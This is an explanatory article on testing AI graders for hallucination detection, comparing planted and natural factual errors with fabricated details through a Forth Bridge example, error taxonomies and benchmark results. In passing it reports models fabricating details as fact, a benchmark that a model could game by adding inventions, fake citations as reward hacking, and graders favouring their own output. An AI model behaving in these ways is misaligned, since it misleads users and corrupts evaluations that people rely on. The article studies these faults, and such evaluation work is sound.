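# Detecting fabricated details and wrong answers with AI graders

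## What separates a wrong answer from a fabricated detail?

An AI grader is a language model that scores or checks an answer, usually one from another language model. Papers usually call the grader an LLM (large language model) judge and the practice LLM-as-a-judge. A grader can work through a large test set without human markers and can write out its reasons as it goes, the two advantages that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists.

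A model may give a wrong answer, such as a date that any encyclopedia contradicts. It may also fabricate a detail, such as a name, a quotation or a small anecdote, which an encyclopedia may neither confirm nor contradict. Researchers call both "hallucination", and some of the disagreement over how well graders detect hallucination comes from using one word for both.

### What graders do

In benchmarks, graders replace people who would otherwise mark thousands of answers by hand. In products, a developer can pass each answer through a grader before a user reads it. Lynx, one of the detection models that *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares with its own, specialises in systems that look up documents and answer from them. Developers also train models on the grades. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists both learning from AI feedback and automatic model evaluation as uses for graders that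 choose between two answers. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), single scores matter more for reward modelling, where a number represents an answer's quality and the model in training learns to raise it.

Many graders return a score. For example, a prompt printed in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tells the grader to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness and to return a single integer from 0 to 100 with no explanation. The grader might deduct many points for an invented detail, a few or none, and nobody can tell from the integer alone whether it noticed the detail. A pass-or-fail verdict is less fine-grained than a score, but it is easier to test.

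Other graders choose between two answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines this as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns the label of one response. The output doesn't show why the grader chose it. The sample prompt for this format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists "depth of explanation" as a criterion alongside helpfulness and accuracy, and a grader can easily mistake a made-up anecdote for depth. The most informative format is a list of errors, where the grader marks each faulty phrase and often names the type of error.

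A grader's input matters as much as its output. A blind grader gets the answer, and perhaps the question, and can check the answer only against what it learned in training. An informed grader also gets a source that the answer should be consistent with. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a reference answer for factual tasks in particular, since the grader's own knowledge of the facts may be unreliable.

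### One answer in four versions

In this hypothetical example, a user asks about the opening of the Forth Bridge, the railway bridge west of Edinburgh, and gets one of four answers.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | The Prince of Wales opened the Forth Bridge on 4 March 1890. During the ceremony he secured the last rivet, which was gilded. |
| Wrong year | The Prince of Wales opened the Forth Bridge on 4 March 1893. During the ceremony he secured the last rivet, which was gilded. |
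| Invented worker | The correct answer, plus: "Beforehand, a riveter named Alexander Geddie lent him a pair of gloves against the wind." |
| *Dolphin* | The correct answer, plus: "Beforehand, he boarded the steam launch *Dolphin* to see the bridge from below." |

The date, the Prince and the last rivet are easy to confirm. Network Rail, which owns the bridge, and the National Library of Scotland both give all three. The launch is much more obscure. It appears in The Forth Bridges' *The Grand Opening of the Forth Bridge*, a local account in which the royal party crosses by train, boards the *Dolphin* at North Queensferry, circles the island of Inchgarvie and returns to the train for the rivet.

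Geddie and his gloves have no source. They gain some credibility from the real day, which was so windy that the Prince had to cut his speech short, and good fabrications generally draw on real facts in this way. The *Dolphin* sentence is a true-but-obscure control, a real detail about as unfamiliar as the invented one and similar in length and shape. A grader that flags both sentences has reacted to unfamiliarity.

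### False, made up, or impossible to check

"Hallucination" can mean that a claim is false, that its writer made it up, or that the grader cannot check it. These problems often occur together, but they are distinct.

The claim that the bridge opened in 1893 is a factual error, and every source on the subject contradicts it. The error doesn't show whether the model made the year up. The model might have guessed, confused the bridge with another one, or picked up the year from a bad web page, and the claim would be equally wrong in each case.

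A detail is fabricated if the writer made it up and stated it as fact. Such details are usually false, but they can be true by luck. For example, a model with no information about the royal party's movements might write that they travelled on a boat called *Dolphin*, because a boat trip seems plausible for Victorian dignitaries and *Dolphin* sounds like the name of a boat. That detail would be fabricated even though the sentence is true and matches the one in the table word for word. A grader that reads only the text couldn't distinguish this lucky guess from a researched fact. We can't be certain that the detail about Geddie is false either, since Network Rail puts the workforce at 4,600 men at the height of construction, and one of them may have had that name and a spare pair of gloves.

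A claim is unverifiable when the evidence the grader has neither supports nor contradicts it. The same sentence can therefore get a different label when the evidence changes. With Network Rail's short history of the bridge, the grader can correct 1893, but the page doesn't mention a launch or gloves, so both details are unverifiable. Canmore's *Forth Bridge Works*, a catalogue entry for an 1885 photograph, shows a steam tug called *Dolphin* at the site, which makes the boat trip more plausible but doesn't confirm it. The account from The Forth Bridges directly supports the *Dolphin* sentence. Geddie remains unverifiable against all of these pages, though a complete wage book that didn't list him would probably contradict the claim about him.

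Sources can also disagree. Network Rail writes that the Prince knighted the engineer Benjamin Baker at the ceremony. According to The Forth Bridges, the Prince announced over lunch that Queen Victoria was to honour Baker and three other men. An answer that follows one page will contradict the other, so the verdict depends on which page the grader is given and how it should handle the conflict.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier definitions differ mainly in these two choices, which they call the reference world (whatever counts as the truth for the purpose) and the conflict policy. They define hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling that a user can observe. They also want evaluations to make clear which world they assume, which is sound advice for anyone comparing graders. Read strictly, though, their definition seems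 not to cover the lucky *Dolphin* guess, because the user observes nothing inaccurate.

### How researchers sort the errors

A common way to classify these errors is to compare the output with a source document. Xu and colleagues trace this approach to surveys from 2023, which call an output intrinsic when it contradicts the source and extrinsic when it cannot be verified from the source. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction but call the two categories "contradiction with input content" and "baseless information". In one of their examples of baseless information, the task is to correct a misspelt sentence about a dog barking at its foe, and the output adds that the foe was a squirrel on a nearby branch.

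In a summary of Network Rail's history, the year 1893 contradicts the source, while Geddie and the *Dolphin* are additions to it, though the *Dolphin* detail is true. It makes sense to flag both additions because the task was to stick to the source, and Xu and colleagues accordingly restrict "baseless information" to tasks with that requirement. The case for flagging additions is much weaker for an open question. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *PFME* that extra information from a chatbot may still be useful if it is factual.

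Open questions need a scheme without a fixed source. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, proposed one that later work keeps returning to. They worked with answers from an early-2023 version of ChatGPT and two Llama 2 chat models, all long superseded, and took world knowledge to mean the web documents that a search algorithm ranks as most relevant. Their six types, with their examples about the footballer Lionel Messi, are these:

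| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | One wrong name, date or similar item; replacing it repairs the sentence | Messi's birthday as 12 June instead of 24 June |
| Relation | A wrong verb, preposition or adjective | Messi acquired the club PSG, instead of the reverse |
| Sentence | Evidence contradicts the whole statement | He was never captain of Argentina |
| Invented | The statement rests on an entity that does not exist | His famous "airplane kick" |
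| Subjective | An opinion without universal validity | He is the best player in the world |
| Unverifiable | A factual claim that no retrieved evidence supports or contradicts | He likes singing to his family |

Mishra and colleagues distinguish "invented" from "unverifiable" errors in a footnote. An error is invented if one can verify that the core entity does not exist, and unverifiable if a search finds no evidence either way, as tends to happen with private details. Yet their main text groups both types, along with subjective statements, as "unverifiable statements". Their instructions to the baseline graders make the distinction even less clear, because "invented" there covers entities that "are not known or do not exist". A grader that had never come across the *Dolphin* could label it invented and be following those instructions.

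Geddie would be an invented error if somebody could show that no such riveter existed. Otherwise he is unverifiable, so which label he gets depends on how hard somebody looks. Trained annotators had trouble with the types too. Mishra and colleagues report 75.1% agreement on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% on its exact type, even though annotators had to attach the ten web pages they had looked through before calling anything unverifiable. The paper is also a poor guide to how common unverifiable claims are, because one of its tallies puts them at between 6% and 10% of errors, depending on the model, and another puts them at 40.3%.

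Deng and colleagues called the six types subjective and tried to tighten them. They first ask whether evidence contradicts a statement (a "verifiable error") or can neither support nor refute it ("unverifiable info"). Then they ask whether a small edit could repair it. This scheme puts "invented" under unverifiable info, contrary to the footnote in Mishra's paper. That placement is questionable, since their criteria for "invented" include concepts that violate historical facts, which evidence could presumably contradict. The label matters because their system deletes sentences it classes as "invented" but only attaches a warning to those it classes as "unverifiable", so a user might not see Geddie mentioned at all or might read about him with a warning.

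Xu and colleagues come closest to distinguishing wrong answers from fabricated details. They divide false or baseless claims about the world into fact contradictions, which established knowledge can directly refute, and fact fabrications, which are unverifiable and have no basis in real-world knowledge. The year 1893 is a fact contradiction, specifically a "factual recall error".

Fabrications come in two kinds. A "fabricated entity" is an invented thing with no basis in reality, such as the "Sapphire Lattice", an undersea crystal network that supposedly turns tropical water turquoise. A "fictional attribution" is a made-up claim about someone or something real, such as a claim that Tsar Nicholas II held secret negotiations with the British government. Geddie partly fits both kinds because he is an invented man who does something for a real prince.

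This scheme has a weakness. By definition, reliable sources cannot directly confirm or disprove a fictional attribution, but under the criteria that Xu and colleagues used to filter and annotate their examples, such a claim "can be refuted through careful analysis and reasoning". The two may be compatible, since the definition rules out only direct confirmation or disproof. Still, a grader faces a different task when careful reasoning can refute a claim than when nothing available can confirm or refute it, and the gloves example is closer to the second kind.

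*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) uses the confidence a model expresses to separate hallucinations from other errors. In this benchmark, human annotators judged 17 models' answers to 827 Arabic questions, treating all hallucinations as errors but not all errors as hallucinations. A model that wrongly states as fact that the bridge opened in 1893 has hallucinated, while one that gives the same year but admits it isn't sure has only made an error.

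The rule sensibly credits honest doubt, but it fits badly with the rest of the paper. Alansari and Luqman define an error as "any other incorrect output", which, taken literally, would exclude hallucinations. They also write that content unsupported by the input counts as a hallucination "even if it is factually correct". The *Dolphin* in a summary of Network Rail's page would then be a hallucination even though it isn't false, and it could count as an error only because the model added something its source didn't support.

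Alansari and Luqman call an answer a partial hallucination when the main answer is correct but the model adds something inaccurate. Annotators record the inaccurate words but label the answer "no hallucination". They would label the invented-worker version the same way, so a model could add an invented detail like Geddie to every correct answer without hurting its score on the benchmark's main measure.

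### Measuring a grader

Testing a grader requires answers already known to be right or wrong. Experimenters usually make the wrong ones by planting an error, either a factual mistake or a fabrication, in a correct answer. If a grader reads 100 answers with planted errors and 100 correct ones, and flags 60 of the faulty answers and 20 of the correct ones, it misses 40 faulty answers and raises 20 false alarms.

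Recall is the share of real defects that the grader flags, here 0.60. Precision is the share of its flags that point at a real defect, here 60 out of 80, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.67. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the grader flags, here 0.20. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of sound items that the grader does not flag, (0.60 + 0.80) ÷ 2 = 0.70. Random guessing would score 0.50 on average.

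A grader that flags everything is useless, but its recall of 1.00 and precision of 0.50 give it the same F1 as the previous grader, 0.67. Its balanced accuracy is 0.50, which is no better than chance. Recall reported without a false-alarm rate is even less informative than F1.

Scores also depend on whether a grader must name the type of error or only find the faulty sentence. Mishra and colleagues score each sentence, calculate precision and recall for each of the six types, and average the six F1 values. If a grader flags Geddie as "unverifiable" when the answer key says "invented", it gets a miss for "invented" and a false alarm for "unverifiable", even though it found the right sentence. They also report a simpler test in which any flag on a faulty sentence counts. Xu and colleagues also give an F1 for each type. Without retrieved background knowledge, their detector did better on both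 kinds of fabrication than on either kind of contradiction.

The test's result then depends on which sound answers it includes. If they all look like the correct version in the table, a grader can catch Geddie every time, with no false alarms, by flagging any name it doesn't recognise. If they include the *Dolphin* version, the same method produces a false alarm each time the launch appears.

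## How are graders tested with planted fabrications?

Experimenters plant fabrications because real ones are slow to collect. Someone must first confirm that a detail was made up, which may be impossible for a name like Alexander Geddie.

### Making the altered answers

The procedure starts with a sound answer. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write the original answers and checked a random quarter of them by hand. They accepted a few flaws in the originals because they only wanted to know whether the score would drop once they added an error. This reasoning works for scores, but a grader that gives pass-or-fail verdicts might rightly fail a flawed original, and the experimenter would count that as a false alarm.

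Next, the experimenter chooses a type of error that fits the answer. A dosage error, for instance, needs an answer that mentions medication. In the medical study *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), two models separately select the types that fit, and a type is used only if both select it. An editing model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the main results, then rewrites the answer to include the error, with the aim of leaving everything else unchanged.

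The type of planted error also determines what the test measures. An instruction to change a date produces a factual error, while one to add an incident involving a made-up person produces a fabrication. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark of legal briefs, plants both types and labels them separately. Some of its citations refer to cases that don't exist, while others give the wrong name or page number for a real case.

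The experimenter then has to confirm that the edit contains the intended error and changes nothing else. When Doddapaneni and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to insert errors, it sometimes made the wrong kind of error, or described the right one in its reasoning but left it out of the answer. So they had 17 graduate students compare the altered answers with the originals and decide whether each change deserved a lower score. *When Rubrics Fail* uses automatic checks and a review by a model, with clinicians reviewing a subset.

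When the planted fabrication is a whole sentence, the experimenter can easily check that nothing else in the answer changed. Deleting the sentence about Geddie, for example, should leave text that matches the correct Forth Bridge answer character for character. Someone still has to check that Geddie wasn't a real riveter.

Lastly, the grader assesses both versions. If it gives scores, it has detected the error when the altered answer scores lower than the original. If it chooses between two answers, it should choose the original. Experimenters often run this comparison twice, swapping the order, because graders can favour whichever answer comes first. If it gives pass-or-fail verdicts, it should pass the original and fail the altered version. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of invented computer code, gives credit only when a grader gets both verdicts right. Tossing a coin for each verdict would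 earn credit a quarter of the time, so scores on this measure look low compared with balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5.

### Scores, choices and reference answers

Doddapaneni and colleagues made 2,400 altered answers to test AI graders. Of these, 1,884 contain an error from one of 22 categories, and the other 516 contain only harmless changes, such as a paraphrase. The graders were GPT-4 Turbo and other models of its time, so the detection rates are out of date, but the comparison of grading formats is still useful.

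Six of the categories concern facts. Four of these change a true detail, for example by replacing 1987 with 1887 or Poland with London, and one removes an important fact. Only the category called "incorrect fact" adds something, namely a new false statement that fits the topic. This is the closest match to the invented worker, and it has 68 answers. GPT-4 Turbo's results in four of the formats were as follows:

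| Format | Errors caught, all factual categories | Added false facts caught | Harmless edits that changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with an explanation | 46% | 29 of 68 | 29% |
| Score on a named criterion, with a rubric | 24% | 15 of 68 | 3% |
| Choice between two answers, with a criterion and rules | 58% | 43 of 68 | 28% |
| Score against a reference answer | 89% | 66 of 68 | 37% |

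Giving the grader a reference answer helped most, but this was an easy version of the task. The reference was the original answer, so the grader could look for differences between two nearly identical texts. Any score below a perfect 10 counted as a detection. By that standard, Llama 3 70B caught 99% of the factual errors, but it gave full marks to only 13% of the answers with harmless edits.

The last column casts doubt on Doddapaneni and colleagues' conclusion that, for single scores, simple prompts work better than prompts with detailed criteria. The simple prompt mostly made GPT-4 Turbo more likely to change its score. Without the rubric and criterion, the grader caught almost twice as many factual errors, but it also changed its score far more often when nothing was wrong. Balanced accuracy was about 0.59 for the simple prompt and 0.61 for the detailed one, though these figures are approximate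 because the harmless edits weren't limited to factual questions.

Added false facts were about as hard to catch as changed ones. When GPT-4 Turbo gave a score with an explanation, it caught 43% of the additions, 49% of the wrong names and 41% of the wrong numbers. Each category had fewer than 100 answers, so these differences are too small to rank the categories. The additions aren't quite fabrications in the sense used here. The students had to judge that each addition deserved a penalty, which is easier when available evidence contradicts it, so probably few of them are as uncheckable as the detail about Geddie's gloves.

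A grader may also notice a mistake without lowering its score. In one format, the prompt told GPT-4 Turbo to assess factual answers for hallucination in particular, but it lowered its score for only 17 of the 68 additions. A second model read the explanations for the other 51 and found that 14 of them mentioned some mistake, though not necessarily the planted one.

### Adding errors by degrees

Planting one error shows whether a grader reacts to errors, but not whether it deducts more for worse answers. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"), measured this with a set of tools called TruthEval. They took 100 questions with long answers from Google's Natural Questions dataset and had a model write five versions of each answer. The first is a faithful paraphrase, and each later version replaces more of the facts. In an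 answer about American independence, the date of the Declaration changes from 4 July 1776 to 5 August 1776 and then to 1781, and in the last version the colonies leave Spanish rule instead of British. The last version changes 80% of the facts, according to Gatti Pinheiro's summary of the project in *Can We Trust the Judges?*.

They compared two ways of scoring these answers. In direct grading, a model reads the answer alongside the reference and scores the answer from 1 to 5. In a claim-by-claim pipeline, a model splits the answer into short claims, a second step compares each claim with the reference, and the score depends on how many claims the reference supports.

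If scores fell in perfect proportion to the damage, the correlation between the two would be −1. It ranged from −0.62 to −0.74 for six direct graders and from −0.82 to −0.87 for three pipelines. The pipelines also did better on Kendall's tau, which measures only whether the versions come out in the right order (−0.94 to −0.96, against −0.70 to −0.86). Llama 3.3 70B was in both groups. Its correlation was −0.74 as a direct grader and −0.83 when it only split the answers into claims and a small model specialised in judging whether one text supports another did the comparison.

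The pipelines clearly tracked this damage better, but the test favors them because damage is roughly the share of facts that the model changed, and a pipeline's score is roughly the share left unchanged. A direct grader might reasonably deduct three points for the first serious error and little for the next few, which would lower its correlation with the damage. Every method also had the reference answer, so the results don't apply to blind graders.

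TruthEval tests factual errors but hardly any fabrications. Its prompt instructs the editing model to replace one gas or country with another, and not to invent terminology. It contains no instruction to add an incident or person. If the reference mentioned neither Geddie nor the *Dolphin*, a claim-by-claim pipeline would presumably mark both as unsupported.

### Inventing an answer that the source lacks

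In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) plant fabrications in conversations about a document, such as a research paper or a company's annual filing. A grader sees two conversations about the same document, one of which has a flaw in a single reply. One of the seven types of flaw is a "fabricated answer", in which the user asks something the document can't answer and the assistant confidently makes up a reply.

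GPT-5.5 wrote the two conversations separately. If one were a copy of the other with a small edit, a grader could find the flaw just by comparing them. The better conversation also includes a question whose answer isn't in the document, but the assistant admits this, so the grader can't succeed just by spotting such a question. GPT-5.5 then checked that the plan made sense, that the flaw appeared only in the intended reply, and that the document supported every factual claim outside that reply. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed these checks, and later filtering left 652.

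Tang and colleagues tested 21 graders, which had to identify the better of two conversations, the faulty reply and the type of flaw. They rated the difficulty of each pair of conversations on the Elo scale used in chess, where a higher rating means that more graders, or stronger ones, got the pair wrong. The median rating was 1,525 for failing to ask a needed clarifying question and 1,475 for disorganised answers. Fabricated answers and needless refusals were the easiest, at 849. Fabrications may have been easier still, because the researchers removed pairs on which all graders got the same result. They removed 52 of the 156 fabrication pairs for this reason, and the graders had probably got most of those 52 right.

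Tang and colleagues attribute this to graders being able to check fabrications directly against the document, so the result applies to informed graders. It also can't show whether fabrications are easier to catch than wrong dates, because *RankJudge* has no category for plain factual errors. The checks removed any pair with an unsupported claim elsewhere, so graders never saw true details that the document omits and could find the fabrication by looking for the one unsupported claim.

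### How false alarms can reverse the result

The absence of such details can change which type of error seems harder. Suppose that a grader produces these results:

| Planted error | Flagged | Sound items for comparison | Flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 80 of 100 | True-but-obscure details | 75 of 100 | (0.80 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.525 |
| Wrong fact | 60 of 100 | Clean answers | 10 of 100 | (0.60 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.75 |

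The grader catches 80% of fabrications and 60% of wrong answers, so fabrications are easier to detect when judged by recall. They are far harder when judged by balanced accuracy, because the grader also flags 75% of unfamiliar details that are true. Its balanced accuracy on fabrications is 0.525, and guessing would score 0.5. With only 100 items in each group, the gap between 80% and 75% could easily be due to chance.

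Counting false alarms isn't enough if the sound items are too easy. If the experimenter compared the same 80 detections with the clean answers, balanced accuracy for fabrications would be (0.80 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.85, and the grader would look excellent. The obvious comparison for a wrong year is the same answer with the right year, and for Geddie it is the *Dolphin* version.

Few published tests check how often graders flag correct details that are as obscure as the planted errors. Doddapaneni et al. and Gharsallah et al. use paraphrases and other harmless edits as controls, but these add no obscure facts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) counts false alarms on error-free answers. On one question-answering dataset, a blind grader that saw the question flagged 54% of the correct answers. But the paper used the dataset's ordinary correct answers and did not match them to the errors for obscurity.

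*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tests graders on 80 false claims and 80 true ones about invented people, where "true" means true in the experiment's fictional world. Graders accepted the true claims at nearly the same rates as the false ones in every condition. A grader that rejected most claims would have caught most of the false ones without being able to tell them from the true ones. However, the claims aren't part of longer answers.

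Tests of citations and code have natural controls, because real references and software packages can be as obscure as invented ones. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests a grader on model-written citations that people had labelled as real or fabricated, with none planted. An initial hand-check found the grading system 96% correct, but that check couldn't distinguish it from a grader that calls every citation real. In a test with 73 fabricated citations, recall and precision were both 0.78, and the grader's typical mistake was to call a real citation fabricated.

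*Delulu* pairs each invented piece of code with the correct one. In its first round, four leading models all scored below 56% on lines that load a software package, where they had to accept the real package and reject the fake one.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses matched decoys for a different problem, detecting outdated documents. Some graders missed outdated documents when they also had a record that wrongly listed them as current. Three of these graders recovered most or all of the lost catches after being warned that the record was incomplete, but their false alarms on the decoys also rose again. Counting only the catches would have hidden this drawback.

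None of these tests uses two copies of the same prose answer, one with an invented detail and the other with a matching real one, as the Forth Bridge example does.

### When the planted error is faulty

Even with good controls, a grader may react to something other than the planted error, such as an inconsistency left by the edit. In a TruthEval example about the song "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", the altered answer names Henry Bishop as the composer, but the next sentence describes what Foster had in mind when he composed it. A grader can catch this contradiction without knowing who wrote the song. In another example, one of the "errors" changes "264 times" to "approximately 264 times", which is hardly wrong. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge both problems but don't know how common they are.

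The choice of editing model also affects how graders rank. In *RankJudge*, GPT-5.5 ranked second among the graders when it had written the conversations, but seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 had written them. Opus ranked third on its own conversations and eleventh on GPT-5.5's. Tang and colleagues attribute this to graders favouring their own output. The other 19 graders kept almost the same order, so the simplest precaution is to leave the editing model out of the ranking.

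Graders often prefer longer answers, which is a particular problem for testing with fabrications. Adding Geddie lengthens an answer, while changing a year barely affects its length. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) measured this preference by padding answers with repeated sentences, which makes them worse. A small Qwen model preferred the padded version in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones, although the test used only ten original answers per language. A grader that chooses an answer with a fabrication may have failed to detect it, or detected it and still favored the answer for its extra detail. Testing the grader with a true but obscure sentence of the same length helps to separate these explanations.

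The planted detail may also turn out to be true. Some of the "hallucinated" code in the first version of *Delulu* may have been valid, so a grader that correctly accepted it would have lost credit. *Delulu* dealt with this by running the code, but prose can't be tested that way. *Who Checks the Citations?* guarantees that its invented cases are false by placing them in court reporters (published series of decisions) that don't exist. However, a grader that knows the real reporters can reject the citation without looking for the case. In general, the surer an experimenter can be that a detail is false, the more likely a grader could find evidence against it, so a test that uses only provably false details leaves out the fabrications that are hardest to check.

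Finally, the software that generates the test can fail. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes having DeepSeek write a correct and a hallucinated answer about each of 500 Turkish texts for his own research. Graders had to choose the correct one. The model GLM-5.2 chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English benchmark. It had scored 54% in an earlier sample of 50. When Gemini wrote the Turkish answers instead, GLM chose correctly every time. Ballı concluded that the problem lay in the combination of DeepSeek as writer and GLM as grader, although GLM's mostly Chinese and English training data had first seemed to explain the low scores.

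The real cause was a program setting that limited both the graders' verdicts and DeepSeek's answers to five tokens, the word fragments that models produce. Five tokens are enough for a verdict of "A" or "B", but the limit cut the hallucinated answers to about two words. Ballı later read these answers and found that 81% were the beginnings of phrases such as "of course", 12% repeated the correct answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. With a limit of 300 tokens, GLM chose correctly every time on DeepSeek's answers too.

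More data and experiments hadn't exposed the fault because they all relied on the graders' verdicts, and nobody had looked at the answers. If a fixed rule makes the edits, a program can check them. Ballı took 50 sentences, replaced a number in 30 and deliberately left 20 unchanged. A simple text comparison found all 20 unchanged sentences, but the comparison wouldn't recognise a replacement that happened to be true.

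For hallucinations that a model writes freely, he recommends reading 15 to 20 from each combination of model, language and prompt before calculating any results. If 30% of the items are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item. If only 10% are faulty, the same chance requires reading 44, and someone who reads 20 has about a one-in-eight chance of seeing none.

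## Without a source, which does a grader catch more often?

Blind graders catch fabrications more often than factual errors when researchers plant the errors, but most of that gap disappears when the errors are ones chatbots made by accident.

### A detector trained on both kinds of error

Xu and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using categories that separate fabrications from contradictions of known facts. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters to read a task and an answer, name the type of error, mark the faulty words and correct them. To create training and test data, they had GPT-4o plant one error of a chosen type in a correct answer. Their test set, HADTest, has 1,124 faulty answers, which they checked by hand, and 1,124 correct ones.

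Four of the types concern facts about the world: invented things, invented claims about real things, single wrong facts ("factual recall errors"), and errors involving several facts ("factual inference errors"), such as mixing up two events or reversing cause and effect.

| Type | Cases | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated entity | 74 | 74% | 90% | 81.5 | 98.0 |
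| Fictional attribution | 67 | 55% | 97% | 70.5 | 87.9 |
| Factual recall error | 66 | 32% | 41% | 35.9 | 37.8 |
| Factual inference error | 54 | 17% | 69% | 26.9 | 52.2 |

In total, the detector found and correctly labelled 92 of 141 fabrications but 30 of 120 factual errors, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The difference in recall between the two kinds of fabrication is less certain. With so few cases, the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 35 percentage points.

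False alarms don't explain the result. The detector put an error label on 14% of the sound answers, but it rarely misused the two fabrication labels. It was wrong in 1 of the 38 cases where it applied "fictional attribution", compared with 30 of the 51 where it applied "factual recall error".

The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it counts as a miss any error that the detector finds but assigns to the wrong type. Xu and colleagues report that the detector often confused the two types of factual error. But it also often labeled factual errors "no hallucination", so many of the misses are real. They attribute these to a lack of background knowledge.

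A bigger concern is that GPT-4o wrote the errors in both the training set and the test set. The detector was trained on about 9,000 examples of each factual type, so wrong facts and inventions were equally represented. But it may have learned how GPT-4o's inventions tend to sound. A detector could learn to flag names like the undersea "Sapphire Lattice" without any knowledge of the sea. It did well on several outside benchmarks, so it must have learned more than patterns in GPT-4o's writing, but those results don't compare fabrications with factual errors.

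The exact figures are also uncertain. The breakdown by type gives an average recall of 64% across all twelve labels (eleven types of error and "no hallucination"), but the paper's main results give 77% for what should be the same model. One of the tables may describe a different version.

Xu and colleagues then used the whole task and answer as a search query and added a relevant passage from Wikipedia to the detector's input. Scores rose for all four types, but by only two points for single wrong facts, even though these seem the easiest to look up. Perhaps the search often returned a passage on the right topic that didn't mention the fact in question.

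The large gains on fabrications are harder to interpret. Wikipedia has no passage about the Sapphire Lattice, so the search results won't mention it, and the detector may treat that absence as evidence against it. The same reasoning would count against the *Dolphin*, the real but obscure launch in the Forth Bridge example. HADTest has no real but obscure details like this as controls.

### Newer graders on the same answers

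In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave the same answers to six general-purpose graders. One was OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and the others were decision models, which choose a verdict from a fixed list and return a probability for each option, with no explanation. The graders saw the question and the answer but no source. Their task was simpler than that of Xu's detector because each prompt asked about one kind of error. One prompt asked whether the answer contained a factual contradiction, and another asked whether it contained a factual fabrication.

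Liu and colleagues asked the same questions about FAVABench, a set of chatbot answers that Mishra and colleagues had annotated by hand. The chatbots made the errors in these answers themselves, so none were planted. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Sol and two of the decision models, Jev from TypeSafe AI and one from Perplexity.

| Grader | Test set | Factual errors: caught / false alarms | Balanced accuracy | Fabrications: caught / false alarms | Balanced accuracy |
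|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | HADTest | 72% / 12% | 0.80 | 92% / 7% | 0.93 |
| Perplexity | HADTest | 59% / 6% | 0.77 | 92% / 3% | 0.95 |
| Jev | HADTest | 58% / 8% | 0.75 | 95% / 20% | 0.87 |
| GPT-6 Sol | FAVABench | 83% / 48% | 0.67 | 59% / 22% | 0.68 |
| Perplexity | FAVABench | 72% / 42% | 0.65 | 44% / 16% | 0.64 |
| Jev | FAVABench | 62% / 29% | 0.67 | 75% / 34% | 0.71 |

On HADTest, all six graders did better on fabrications than on wrong answers, by 12 to 18 points of balanced accuracy. GPT-6 Sol caught more fabrications and also raised fewer false alarms, so its advantage didn't come just from flagging more text. These graders didn't have to choose between a dozen labels, so the scoring problem in Xu's results can't explain the advantage.

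On FAVABench, the advantage disappears for most graders, although recall alone would suggest that they detect factual errors better than fabrications. GPT-6 Sol caught 83% of the passages with factual errors and only 59% of those with fabrications. But it also flagged 48% of the 153 sound passages when the prompt asked about factual errors, and only 22% of the same passages when it asked about fabrications. Five of the six graders caught more factual errors than fabrications, and the same five raised more false alarms when looking for factual errors. Some of these alarms may have been correct, if the annotators missed a mistake.

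The difference between the two sets probably has several causes. GPT-4o was prompted to invent details for HADTest, and the results can be outlandish. One answer lists the three important inventions of the 20th century as the airplane, the automobile and the "chromoflare device". A grader can doubt that device without knowing much about the history of technology. A chatbot that is trying to answer correctly probably fabricates less outlandish details.

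The categories also overlap more in FAVABench. Its fabrications include opinions stated as fact, and 115 passages contain both a fabrication and a factual error, which is more than half of each group. A grader looking for fabrications could therefore get credit for flagging a passage because of a wrong date, which would bring the two scores closer together.

The sound answers also differ. HADTest covers arithmetic, paraphrasing and story writing as well as factual questions, and Liu and colleagues used all of its sound answers as controls. Many of these would give a grader little reason to suspect an invented fact. FAVABench's sound passages all answer requests for information, so they contain more names and dates that a grader might doubt.

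Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium*, a review of how researchers build hallucination benchmarks, that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, so scores from differently built benchmarks aren't directly comparable. On that view, the gap between GPT-6 Sol's 0.93 on one set and 0.68 on the other doesn't measure how much harder accidental fabrications are to catch. It is safer to compare fabrications with wrong answers within each set. Graders clearly catch fabrications more often on HADTest, while FAVABench shows no consistent difference.

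### Inventing the whole subject

A grader with no knowledge of something might reasonably answer "I don't know", but Liu and colleagues required a verdict. They also collected probabilities, which were of limited help with GPT-6 Sol. Across all error types in the study, it gave at least 90% confidence for 88% of its verdicts, and these included 69% of its mistakes.

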